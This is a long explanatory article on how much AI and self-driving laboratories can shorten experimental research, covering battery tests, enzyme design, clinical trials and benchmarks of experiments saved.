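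Newer models need fewer cycles. *HyBattNet* (2025) reports a typical error of 181 cycles using only the first 30 cycles, compared with 214 for an earlier model that used 100. On the Stanford machine, 30 cycles would take little more than a day. However, shortening the test can make predictions less accurate. In *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026), the error fell steadily as the model received more early cycles. Handling also matters again once a test lasts only a day. Attia and colleagues estimate that people can practically change cells only once or twice a day, and each change disturbs the chamber's temperature.

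### Where the predictions fail

In the nine-protocol check, the predicted lifetimes were too high by 145 cycles on average, and the typical error was 20.1 per cent. The researchers attributed this to storage. All the cells had been packed on the same date, but those in the check had been stored up to 20 months longer than the training cells. The training cells were all of similar age, so the model could not learn how storage affects lifetime.

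Most of the predictions were too high by a similar amount, so the ranking of the protocols hardly changed. Subtracting the average excess reduced the error to 9.46 per cent. The uncorrected model was good enough to choose a protocol, but a manufacturer who used it to set a warranty would have promised too much. The researchers could measure the error only because they had run the cells to failure.

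Predictions can fail more seriously when the battery or the type of damage changes. *An open access tool for exploring machine learning model choice* (2022) reports that when researchers applied a widely cited early-life model to other battery datasets, many of the predicted lifetimes were physically impossible. The researchers concluded that the model's measurements probably reflected one kind of damage, which occurs when lithium iron phosphate cells charge quickly. Even within that chemistry, errors can also grow when a cell degrades faster than the training cells. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), one test cell lost a tenth of its capacity by cycle 100, while the fastest-ageing training cell took 214 cycles. Every method the researchers tried had larger errors on that test cell.

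A model can also be accurate for a reason that doesn't apply to its next use. Geslin, van Vlijmen and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting the appropriate features in battery lifetime predictions*, found that some early measurements partly reflect how a cell was charged. These measurements help predict differences between charging protocols, as in the fast-charging search, but they help much less in a factory, where every cell gets the same treatment and the aim is to find the weak ones. Lifetimes are also harder to predict when drivers charge and discharge their batteries irregularly than under uniform laboratory cycles, according to *Chemistry-aware battery degradation prediction under simulated real-world cyclic protocols* (2025).

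Researchers are trying to make the predictions apply more widely. The *Pretrained battery transformer* is an attempt to build a general model for many kinds of battery. *Early-Cycle Current Pulses Enable ML-Based Battery Cycle Life Predictions Across Manufacturers* (2024) proposes sending short pulses of current through a cell early in its life to get information that holds across manufacturers. Both methods still have to learn from cells with known lifetimes, which someone must first run to failure.

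### When to pay for the slow measurement

A 100-cycle battery test is a proxy for cycle life. AI developers use small training runs as proxies for large ones, and drug developers use early biological signs as proxies for clinical trial outcomes. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes a general rule for using proxies in a self-driving laboratory. A model predicts the result of the full measurement from the proxy and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. The laboratory uses the prediction if the uncertainty is low and makes the full measurement otherwise.

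Hur and Lee give the example of 3D-printed metal parts. Pressing a point into the surface measures hardness quickly, and within one family of alloys, harder metal usually withstands more pull before it breaks. But a hidden pore can make a part break early without affecting the hardness test, so when pores are likely, the laboratory has to pull a sample until it breaks. Hur and Lee are still building their laboratory and have no results yet.

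The time saved depends on how often the model is unsure. Suppose every battery gets a four-day test and a share q of them continue to the full 40 days. The average test then lasts:

4 + 36q days

If a tenth of the cells continue, the average test takes 7.6 days, about a fifth of the time needed to test every cell to failure. If half continue, it takes 22 days, just over half the full time. The wait between rounds can be much longer than the average, because even one cell in a round of 48 that needs the full test will delay the next round to day 40, unless the algorithm goes ahead with a provisional estimate and corrects it later.

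The rule also works only if the model can identify which of its predictions are likely to be wrong. Attia and colleagues had their software flag any prediction whose 95 per cent range was wider than 2,000 cycles. In the final check, it flagged one cell, which turned out to have an ordinary lifetime, but did not detect that the predictions for the whole batch were too high. Hur and Lee plan to test their uncertainty estimates on measurements kept out of the training data. This is sensible, but if those measurements come from the same batch as the training data, the test could miss a change such as longer storage. To catch such changes, a laboratory would also have to run slow tests on some samples whose predictions have low estimated uncertainty, and repeat this when the materials or conditions change.

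Using proxies can also postpone the slowest tests. *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery* describes a search for molecules that could work in organic lasers. Calculations reduced 252 candidates to 51, and robots then made and measured about 15 a day. The researchers chose molecules that dissolve well so they could spread them into thin films quickly instead of depositing them slowly in a vacuum. Two showed promise as laser materials at infrared wavelengths where efficient organic emitters are rare. The researchers have not yet built working devices from them or tested how long such devices last.

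## Protein engineering and clinical trials

Attia's team could cut a 40-day battery test to four days because a cell's voltage shows early signs of wear. Biologists have similar shortcuts for molecules in a test tube, but fewer for animals and patients. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, a January 2026 review by Konstantin Hebenstreit and colleagues in Vienna, estimates how much AI could shorten a whole biomedical project.

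### Estimates for a three-year project

Hebenstreit and colleagues divide research into nine tasks and classify only one, carrying out the experiment, as physical. The other eight count as cognitive and range from reading the literature to getting ethical approval and publishing the results.

The researchers then looked for publications that reported how much AI or automation had sped up some part of research. They found 20 speedup factors in 16 publications. Most were either below 3 or much higher, above 10 for physical work and above 50 for cognitive work. From the lower group, they estimated that current AI could double the speed of both kinds of work. From the higher group, they chose maximum speedups for much more advanced AI of 100 times for cognitive work and 25 times for physical work.

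The cognitive ceiling is based on fairly narrow tasks. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes each. Human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours, so the system was 75 to 300 times faster. Another system finished a computational study in about eight hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks. The review calls this 150 to 300 times faster, but that figure counts every hour of those weeks, including nights and weekends. Based on a 40-hour working week, the system was 35 to 70 times faster.

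The evidence for physical work is weaker. It includes a cloud laboratory's claims about its own service, a student's anecdote and a projection for future laboratories. Some of the speedup factors also measure throughput rather than the duration of a step. A machine that picks out 2,000 bacterial colonies an hour is credited with a speedup of more than 20, although the colonies grow no faster. The review's figure for the Liverpool robot is based on 1,000 experiments taking 5.5 days, but the robot took eight days, including pauses, to run 688. At that pace, 1,000 would take nearly 12 days, which roughly halves the speedup. One platform did shorten a physical step, heating powders for ten minutes instead of two to six hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues included only studies that measured a speedup, so failed attempts are probably missing, and they acknowledge that published figures may tend to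 be optimistic.

They apply the ceilings with the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, 3 of which are biological waiting time that cannot be shortened. If cognitive work goes 100 times faster and the other 9 months of physical work go 25 times faster, the project takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup. Biological waiting rises from 8 per cent of the project to 83 per cent, and even infinitely fast AI and robots could make the project at most 12 times faster.

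The three months of biological time are an assumption, and the answer depends on them more than on either ceiling. In the table, only the biological time varies, and the ceilings stay the same.

| Biological time within the 12 physical months | Length of the project at the ceilings | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7 months | 21 |
| 3 months | 3.6 months | 10 |
| 6 months | 6.5 months | 5.6 |
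| 12 months | 12.2 months | 2.9 |

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight biomedical researchers how the ceilings would apply to projects they had led, which had taken 72 months on average. All seven who rated experimental design thought a hundredfold speedup was too high, and seven of eight thought the same of the 25-fold speedup for carrying out experiments. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another had studied the effects of a treatment three months after giving it. The sample is small, but a speedup factor for a pipetting robot doesn't include delays like these.

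The eight researchers found large speedups more plausible for paperwork, where most of the time goes to waiting. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round, or 0.2 per cent of that time. Software that helped reviewers work twice as fast would hardly change the wait, but an AI reviewer that started at once could remove most of it, if journals accepted its judgement. This kind of wait has no physical minimum. The laboratory that did the work can plan its next experiment as soon as it has the data, so slow peer review mainly delays other groups that could have built on the result.

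### Twenty rounds of enzyme design

One of the review's physical cases is a protein-engineering campaign that could have taken between one week and six months with the same chemistry. SAMPLE, the system that ran the campaign, searches for versions of an enzyme that survive higher temperatures (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024, *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*). The review counts SAMPLE as general-purpose AI, but its software is a statistical model that chooses designs much as the battery search's model chose charging protocols.

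To make a new enzyme, the robots first join ready-made pieces of DNA into a gene. The 34 pieces can form 1,352 different genes. The robots then copy the gene, use it to make the protein, and measure how much heat the protein can take.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Joining the DNA pieces | about 1 hour |
| Copying the gene | 1 hour |
| Making the protein | 3 hours |
| Measuring heat tolerance | 3 hours |
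| Whole round | 9 hours |

Most of this time is spent on reactions and measurements. The DNA pieces sit at 37 °C for an hour, and the protein forms at 30 °C over three hours. In the last step, the robots heat the samples for ten minutes and then measure the enzyme's activity for an hour. These periods and the copying add up to a little over six hours, so even if the robots did everything else instantly, the round would shorten by less than a third.

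Rapp and colleagues ran four separate copies of the software, all starting from the same six natural enzymes. Each copy chose three designs per round for 20 rounds. In the robots' tests, all four found enzymes that tolerated temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the natural ones did. The experiments took place at Strateos, a commercial laboratory that customers operate over the internet. Each round took ten hours spread over two days, so 20 rounds needed about 200 hours of laboratory work, but the campaign lasted just under six months.

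| Part of the campaign | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Laboratory work for 20 rounds | 8 days |
| Pause for a delayed shipment | 75 days |
| All other delays | 97 days |
| Total | 180 days |

The experiments themselves took less than 5 per cent of the time. Rapp and colleagues attribute the other delays to system downtime, robot malfunctions and restocking, but don't say how long each lasted. The two-day schedule also left samples waiting overnight. Twenty rounds at two working days each take eight weeks, which fits the researchers' estimate that better planning would have cut the campaign to two months. They think the system could finish in one to two weeks if it ran continuously.

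People would need an estimated 6 to 12 months for similar work. The review calculates three speedups from these figures: 1 to 2 times for the real campaign, 3 to 6 times with better planning, and about 15 to 50 times with continuous operation. Only the lowest has been achieved. The highest requires no new biology, but supplies would have to arrive on time and machines would have to break rarely. Faster analysis of the results would not have shortened the wait for the shipment. An AI system that also managed the stockroom might have ordered earlier or found another supplier, so automating more than the experiment itself could eliminate much of the six months.

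Chance affected the number of rounds. One copy of the software found highly heat-tolerant enzymes by round 7, while another needed 17 rounds. At two days per round, that is 14 working days versus 34. Small errors in measuring the six starting enzymes had led the copies to choose different designs in the first round, and their searches then drifted further apart. Rapp and colleagues note that for some properties a laboratory could test all 1,352 enzymes in one large round instead of running 20 rounds. This isn't possible with many more candidates, and the same method could build nearly four billion genes from 1,000 short pieces of DNA.

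The three-hour protein step is a shortcut that uses the contents of broken-open bacteria, which can make protein without any cells having to grow. When people later checked the best designs, they used living bacteria to make the enzymes, which took one night to grow a culture and the next night for a second culture to produce protein. All four designs again beat the best natural enzyme, two of them by nearly 10 °C, but the gains were smaller than in the robots' tests.

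### Six rounds with GPT-5

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried to make this cell-free method cheaper. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed the recipes and Ginkgo's robots in Boston tested them. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes. Six rounds over six months used 480 plates and tested 29,527 recipes, and the whole project tested about 36,000.

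The best recipe made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the published record of $698. It also made 27 per cent more protein per litre.

The reactions were supposed to incubate for 20 hours. Six incubations in a row would take five days, so the other 25 weeks or so were not planned incubation time. Even the last three rounds, the fastest, averaged about 20 days each. Handling the plates probably took some of that time, since the last round alone had 128. The laboratory also had other work, and samples sometimes incubated longer than planned when it was busy. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, describes the appeal of running an experiment overnight and having the data by morning. That may be realistic for a single plate, but GPT-5's rounds were weeks apart.

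People still did a good deal of the work. Smith and colleagues say that human work in the experiments was mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials, but Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the robots' programs. When the first round gave erratic results, they changed several of the chemical solutions and tested the new ones by hand. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additional ingredients, and people bought the ones they could find. Most of the enzymes it proposed were not for sale, so the robots never tried them.

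The staff's changes also make it hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. After the third round, they switched to a different DNA template and prepared a better bacterial extract. For the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the existing record. Results then improved sharply. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises the tools and the paper, but Smith and colleagues credit the new DNA and extract as well. The experiment had no comparison group in which GPT-5 used the old materials or another algorithm used the new ones.

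The quick test was also an imperfect predictor of the final result. The $422 recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the small tubes used for the record, but only 0.29 in the plates, where less oxygen reaches the liquid. Another recipe made the same amount in tubes but 0.72 in the plates. Ranking by the plate results alone would have put the cheapest recipe well below the other, so people retested promising mixtures in tubes by hand. OpenAI cautions that the results cover one protein and one production system. When the team tried to make twelve other proteins with one of its recipes, six appeared in large enough amounts to see with a standard laboratory stain.

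### Cells and animals

Cell-free production still depends on living cells. Ginkgo's staff grew bacteria overnight, moved them to a fermenter the next day, then broke them open and froze the extract. The robots used the frozen extract, so growing the cells did not delay each round. Laboratories can avoid this delay whenever they know in advance which cells they will need, but not when each round requires a newly altered organism or when they are studying how living cells change over time.

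Experiments on animals take longer. A mouse needs about three weeks to develop in the womb and another six to eight to reach breeding age, so an experiment that follows three generations takes about seven months. To learn whether a medicine for long-term use causes cancer, toxicologists often give it to rats for two years, which is most of a rat's life. Studying more animals at once makes the result more precise but doesn't shorten the experiment.

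An accurate simulation could eliminate the wait. Hebenstreit and colleagues left simulations out of their estimates because the effect of simulations is hard to predict, and they concede that this omission may make the biological limit look firmer than it is. They call for research into how far simulations can replace experiments on whole organisms. Researchers would first have to check any such simulation against slow experiments, just as the battery researchers had to run cells to failure before they could predict lifetimes.

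### An AI-designed drug in phase III

New drugs usually go through three phases of testing in people. Phase I checks safety in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works and for a suitable dose. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group of patients.

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is one of the most advanced drugs that AI helped to design. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from identifying a biological target to choosing a drug candidate in roughly 18 months. Hebenstreit and colleagues put the usual time at five to six years or more. *AI Meets IPF*, a Springer Nature Communities post by the company's researchers, reports that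 Insilico's projects average 13 months from start to candidate, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years.

The clinical trials have not sped up to the same degree. GEN's *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* describes a phase I trial in 78 healthy people, followed by a phase II trial that assessed patients after 12 weeks of treatment. Phase III will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. Nerandomilast, a rival drug from Boehringer Ingelheim, had phase II and III trials of the same lengths. Its phase II trial measured lung function over 12 weeks in 147 patients (AJMC, the website of a managed-care journal, 2024), and its phase III trial lasted 52 weeks and had 1,177 patients (AJMC, 2025).

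Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) gives September 2025 as the date for the first patient in the rentosertib trial. This is apparently a mistake for September 2026, since Insilico announced the trial in July 2026. With that correction, the company's schedule runs for four years.

| Stage | Planned dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 months |
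| Treating the last patients and analysing the results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 months |
| Preparing the application | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 months |
| Regulator's review | March to September 2030 | 6 months |
| Total | | 48 months |

The 52 weeks of treatment take up only a quarter of the planned 48 months. Finding patients, at an average of about 12 a month, takes more than half. If the company could enrol everyone in three months, by using more hospitals or better ways of finding suitable patients, the total would fall to 25 months. If enrolment, analysis, paperwork and review took no time, the trial would still take a year, so the largest possible speedup with this design is about fourfold.

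Six months is a realistic length for a drug's regulatory review. In September 2026, pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reported that the US regulator had begun reviewing the psoriasis drug zasocitinib and would decide in mid-March 2027.

Finding a candidate quickly also helps little if the candidate fails. When Insilico's researchers published their early phase II results, they noted that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet passed all its clinical tests. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, complained to Scientific American that "we fail 90 percent of the time". If AI raised the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, companies would need on average five candidates for each approved drug instead of ten. That would save a lot of money and work, even though each successful drug would take as long as before.

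### Ways to shorten a trial

Lung-disease trials already save time by using proxy measurements, which doctors call *surrogate endpoints*. Insilico Medicine gives a median survival of about two to four years after diagnosis, so a trial that waited to compare deaths could take several years. The nerandomilast trial instead measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath, and treated hospitalisation and death as secondary outcomes. The danger is that a drug might improve the surrogate without helping patients live longer.

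Why not stop after 12 weeks, as in phase II? The answer depends partly on how many patients the researchers can find. The number they need grows with the square of the scatter in the measurements divided by the effect they hope to detect:

n ∝ (scatter / effect)²

After 52 weeks, patients on the higher dose of nerandomilast had lost 68.8 millilitres less lung capacity than those on placebo. If this benefit builds up steadily, it would be about 16 millilitres after 12 weeks. A 12-week trial would need about 19 times as many patients as a 52-week trial to detect it, assuming the measurements varied as much. A trial designed around 320 patients would instead need about 6,000, and enrolling them at Insilico's planned rate would take 40 years. The increase would be smaller for a drug that acts quickly. More precise measurement would also help, since halving the variation cuts the number of patients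 needed to a quarter.

Researchers can also use an *adaptive design*, in which they decide in advance when to look at the data during the trial and what they may change in response, such as dropping a dose or stopping the trial. If rentosertib's enrolment proceeds steadily, half the patients will have finished treatment by about October 2028, 14 months before the planned final results. A very strong benefit at that point could justify stopping early. The evidence would have to meet a stricter standard than at the end, because each extra look gives an ineffective drug another chance to appear effective by luck. Clinical Research News describes Insilico's actual plan as a traditional trial, in which the company will randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which they receive.

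A company can sometimes skip or merge phases. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that rentosertib went to phase III in China without a phase IIb trial, which would normally test its effect and dose in more patients. For the United States, it mentions a trial that combines the two phases. This shortens the sequence by one trial, but the company begins its longest and most expensive trial knowing less about the drug. If the dose is wrong, the company may not find out until late 2029.

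Running trials side by side saves time when neither needs the other's results. Insilico set up its phase II studies in China and the United States in parallel, and each tested several groups of patients at once. Starting phase III alongside phase II would save more time, but it would expose hundreds of patients to a drug before there was good evidence that it worked.

### Late side effects

None of these methods can reveal a side effect before it happens. Enrolling more patients helps detect rare side effects. If a drug harms one person in 1,000 during the first year, a trial that treats 3,000 people for a year has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. But if the harm takes three years to develop, a one-year trial will miss it even with three million people. A one-year trial also cannot show whether a drug still works in the third year.

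A better understanding of biology might allow researchers to predict some late effects from early signs. To trust those predictions, they would need records of people who had taken similar drugs long enough for late effects to appear, and a drug that works in a new way may have no similar drug to compare it with.

Regulators can let patients have a drug sooner by approving it on early evidence and watching for problems afterwards. Late effects still take just as long to appear, so people will be taking the drug before those effects are known. An unknown risk ten years away may be acceptable to someone with pulmonary fibrosis, who may have only a few years to live, but waiting for more evidence makes more sense for a healthy person who would take a preventive drug for decades.

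## How many experiments can better choices save?

A project that can't shorten its rounds can still finish sooner by reducing N, the number of serial rounds in the formula T = N × (h/s + m). An AI that reasons better might need fewer rounds because it chooses more informative experiments or learns more from each result. Writers on AI have argued since at least 2008 about how much this could reduce N. More recently, chemists and materials scientists have measured how many experiments their algorithms save.

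### Can thinking replace experiments?

The writer Kevin Kelly argued against a scenario in which a superhuman AI transforms the world within days in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. In the scenario, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power in a few hours, works out how proteins fold in a few more, orders custom proteins by post and has working nanotechnology two days later. Kelly thought "not much" would happen on the first day.

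Kelly argues that nobody has the data to explain how cells age, that only experiments can supply it, and that experiments on living things take days, months or years of "calendar time". Simulations don't remove the wait, because researchers must check them against real cells, which change at their own pace. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. He accepts that AI will speed up science, and hopes it will do so significantly.

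This is a good argument against an overnight transformation, but it leaves open how many experiments a problem needs. It also depends on existing data holding few undiscovered answers, which is hard to know until someone has analysed the data well. Protein folding, the problem in the scenario, was a mixed case. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can now predict the structures of most proteins. It learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so the experiments were necessary, but their results contained far more information than people had extracted.

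Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of AI, made the opposite case in a short story published the same year. A humanity with an average IQ of 140 receives a picture every ten years, encoded in flickering stars. By the third picture, physicists have a fairly good theory of the universe shown in the pictures. The senders turn out to be aliens who are running the humans' universe as a simulation and think far more slowly than the humans do. The humans represent a fast AI, and the aliens represent us. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

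The story relies on the fact that a yes-or-no observation can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. With a billion equally likely possibilities, a perfect reasoner would need about 30 observations, while one who ruled out only a quarter each time would need about 73. Observations with more possible outcomes can rule out more at once, and a single video frame contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky assumes that human scientists get nowhere near this limit.

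But most of those bits are redundant or irrelevant, as a computational physicist argues in the 2023 essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Frame 2,001 of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure such an attraction, Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with a 160-kilogram ball and enclose it to keep out the wind. A commenter on the essay defends Yudkowsky by arguing that relativity may be mathematically simple enough for an ideal reasoner to consider early.

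That defence may be right, but considering a theory is much easier than knowing it is true. Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be a candidate. Before relying on it, the AI would have to rule out rival theories that predict the apple would fall in the same way. Even the humans in his story finish by persuading an alien to mix some vials of proteins, and the whole plan takes three alien days.

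### What limits the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects both an instant transformation and the idea that extra intelligence would add very little. He uses the economic idea of marginal returns to argue that extra intelligence helps little when something else is scarce, just as another pilot adds little to an air force with too few planes. He lists five factors that can limit the value of intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these over time, for example by inventing a cell test to replace one on live animals.

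Amodei guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress, and that scientists could often have made them much earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

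Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers need some "irreducible" number of rounds. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. The longer period leaves time for experiments that must be done in sequence, while thousands of others run in parallel. He is therefore much more optimistic about running more experiments in a given time than about shortening each round.

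CRISPR suggests that a shortage of ideas can delay a discovery for decades, but it is a success chosen in hindsight. Other oddities of bacteria may have looked just as promising in the 1980s, and researchers would have had to test them to learn which were useful. Amodei says the tenfold speedup is a guess, and he does not derive it from measurements.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* accepts the logic of Amdahl's law, using the example that a faster ride to the shops doesn't shorten the hour spent choosing groceries. But they argue that a fast thinker could often spend less time on experiments too. It could find the answer in old data, or invent a quicker test that is just as reliable.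 It could run many rough tests in parallel, combine several experiments and untangle the results, or build faster equipment. Or it could skip the test by designing something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is correct.

Designing for every possibility works only when there are few of them. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and one device is unlikely to work for all of them. Real laboratories already use the other methods. The battery team, for instance, combined a quicker test with old data.

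Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people already use careful thought to get by with fewer experiments, and they compare software with space probes as evidence. Software engineers can test a change cheaply, so they try things constantly and fix what breaks. Testing a probe in space costs so much that its designers plan very carefully and pack in as many experiments as they can. The comparison shows that the number of trials depends partly on their price, but not how few would be enough, since probe designers also rely on parts and methods that engineers tested on earlier missions and on the ground.

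Yudkowsky and Soares's historical example, the Human Genome Project, shows a less impressive speedup. It finished in 13 years instead of the planned 15, or about 1.15 times as fast. They point out that better methods allowed researchers to map most of the genome in the last two years. If those methods had existed at the start, the whole project might have taken only a few years, but researchers spent much of the project developing them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the need for data may limit AI, and argue only that the limit is much weaker than it seems.

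### Measuring the savings

None of these writers gives a number for experiments saved. Researchers who build self-driving laboratories do have some, which Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, collected and compared. They use two measures. The *acceleration factor* (AF) compares how many experiments two strategies need to reach the same result:

AF = n_ref / n_AL

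Here n_AL is the number of experiments that the algorithm needs (AL stands for active learning, in which each result influences the next choice), and n_ref is the number that a reference strategy needs. The *enhancement factor* (EF) compares the best results that the two strategies have found after the same number of experiments:

EF(n) = best result of the algorithm after n experiments / best result of the reference after n experiments

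Suppose a chemist wants to raise the yield of a reaction and tries both random conditions and an algorithm.

| Experiments so far | Best yield, random choice | Best yield, algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 44% |
| 10 | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 60% | 88% |
| 60 | 75% | 90% |

Random choice needs 60 experiments to reach a yield of 75 per cent, and the algorithm needs 10, so the acceleration factor is 6. The enhancement factor is highest after 10 experiments, at 75/50 = 1.5. It falls to 1.2 after 60, because random choice eventually finds good conditions too.

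The acceleration factor also depends on the target. A random search has an even chance of finding one of the best 1 per cent of conditions after 69 experiments, but needs 693 for the same chance of finding one of the best 0.1 per cent. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the acceleration factor kept rising until the algorithm had found the best conditions. A laboratory that sets a demanding target will therefore tend to report a larger gain.

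Their search for the term "self-driving lab" found 111 studies, about 40 per cent of which tried to measure performance against an alternative. The comparison covers 42 studies with 63 benchmarks. Acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Enhancement factors usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per dimension. A dimension is one adjustable setting, such as temperature or the amount of an ingredient.

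Acceleration also tended to rise with the number of dimensions. With ten possible values per dimension, two dimensions give 100 combinations and six give a million. Random experiments cover the larger space very thinly, while an algorithm can learn from a few results which directions look promising. This is only a rough trend, since the factor of 100 comes from a search with only four dimensions.

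### What the sixfold figure leaves out

Acceleration factors are most often measured against random choice, but few scientists choose experiments at random. If the chemist with the four-day furnace had been doing so, an algorithm with an acceleration factor of 6 would cut her 20 rounds to about four and her project from 81 days to 16. If she already chose well and the factor was 1.3, she would still need about 15 rounds and 61 days.

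Adesiji and colleagues list 33 acceleration factors individually, and only two involve people. In a simulated search for the best temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and an algorithm needed 10, a factor of about 1.3. The search had only one dimension, which left the algorithm little room to do better. The other comparison, on battery electrolytes, compares a person with random search, so it does not directly test an algorithm against a person.

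In a larger contest, 50 expert chemists and an algorithm worked on the same ten-dimensional problem, using results from reactions that had already been run. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The chemists probably started better because they knew some chemistry, while the algorithm had to learn everything from the results. If each experiment takes a year, the first five choices matter most, because nobody will reach the fifteenth soon.

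Many of the tests also replay old data. The algorithm looks up results one at a time in a table of finished experiments. This requires no new experiments, but the algorithm can choose only conditions that someone has already tried, and every run repeats the same measurement errors. Of the 33 listed factors, 19 come from replays, 7 from simulations and 7 from what the survey classes as physical experiments.

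The median factor is 5 for replays and 18 for physical experiments, so replays do not obviously exaggerate the gain. But the physical cases are few, and some are doubtful. The survey's text describes one of them as a replay of an existing catalyst dataset. Another has a factor of 37.5, apparently because the researchers ran 150 preliminary experiments and the algorithm then beat the best of them in four more. But the algorithm had been trained on those 150 results, so it needed 154 experiments in total. Adesiji and colleagues note that benchmarks often leave out the work of setting up a laboratory and deciding which range of conditions to search.

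A newer benchmark, *RECOB* (Xie, Wan and Chen, 2026), deals with some of these problems. It has 14 tasks built from physical experiments, including those of the Liverpool robot. Xie and colleagues gave ten search methods the same starting data, had each choose 100 experiments one at a time, and repeated every comparison 20 times. Methods that built a model of the results generally beat random and evenly spread choices. But in the main comparison, the result of each chosen experiment was predicted by another model trained on the old data, and the accuracy of these models varied widely between tasks. The comparison also excluded methods that need scientific knowledge of the particular task, so it can't measure how many experiments such knowledge would save.

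### Fewer experiments or fewer rounds

An acceleration factor compares numbers of experiments, and running fewer experiments does not always take less time. With enough equipment, randomly chosen experiments can all run at once, but an algorithm that learns from every result has to wait for each one before choosing the next. The next table applies the chemist's example of 60 random experiments versus 10 chosen in sequence to a test that takes four days.

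| Tests that can run at once | Random choice, 60 tests | Algorithm, 10 tests in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 days | 40 days |
| 6 | 40 days | 40 days |
| 60 | 4 days | 40 days |

With one machine, the algorithm is six times faster. With six machines, the two methods take equally long, and with 60, the algorithm is ten times slower. It still uses far fewer materials. To save time, it could choose several tests per round, as in the battery search, but it would probably need more than 10 tests in all.

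In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran real experiments one at a time, so each experiment saved was also a round saved. Their robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match a target, measured by how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. They compared standard Bayesian optimisation with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which could reason about the results and write its own analysis code. A physical round took about 4.5 minutes. Choosing a mixture took another 16 seconds with Bayesian optimisation and 19 with the agent.

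| Target | Bayesian optimisation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 rounds, about 100 minutes | 10 rounds, about 48 minutes |
| 2 | 34 rounds, about 162 minutes | 23 rounds, about 111 minutes |
| 3 | no match in 48 rounds, about 229 minutes | 11 rounds, about 53 minutes |

Choosing instantly would have made Bayesian optimisation less than 6 per cent faster. On the first target, choosing better halved the time, even though the agent thought for slightly longer. By contrast, *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites a catalyst search in which human reasoning took 34.7 hours over 160 experiments, compared with about an hour for an AI agent. This saves a lot of labour, but it reduces h in the formula and leaves N unchanged.

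The dye result is encouraging but limited evidence, because Qin and colleagues ran each method only once per target. Bayesian optimisation also had to start with 12 random mixtures, whereas the agent started with five it chose itself: an equal mixture of all four liquids, then each liquid alone. That difference could account for up to seven of the eleven rounds the agent saved on each of the first two targets. However, the researchers hid from the agent that the task involved colours, so it could not use its knowledge of dyes.

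### Beyond today's algorithms

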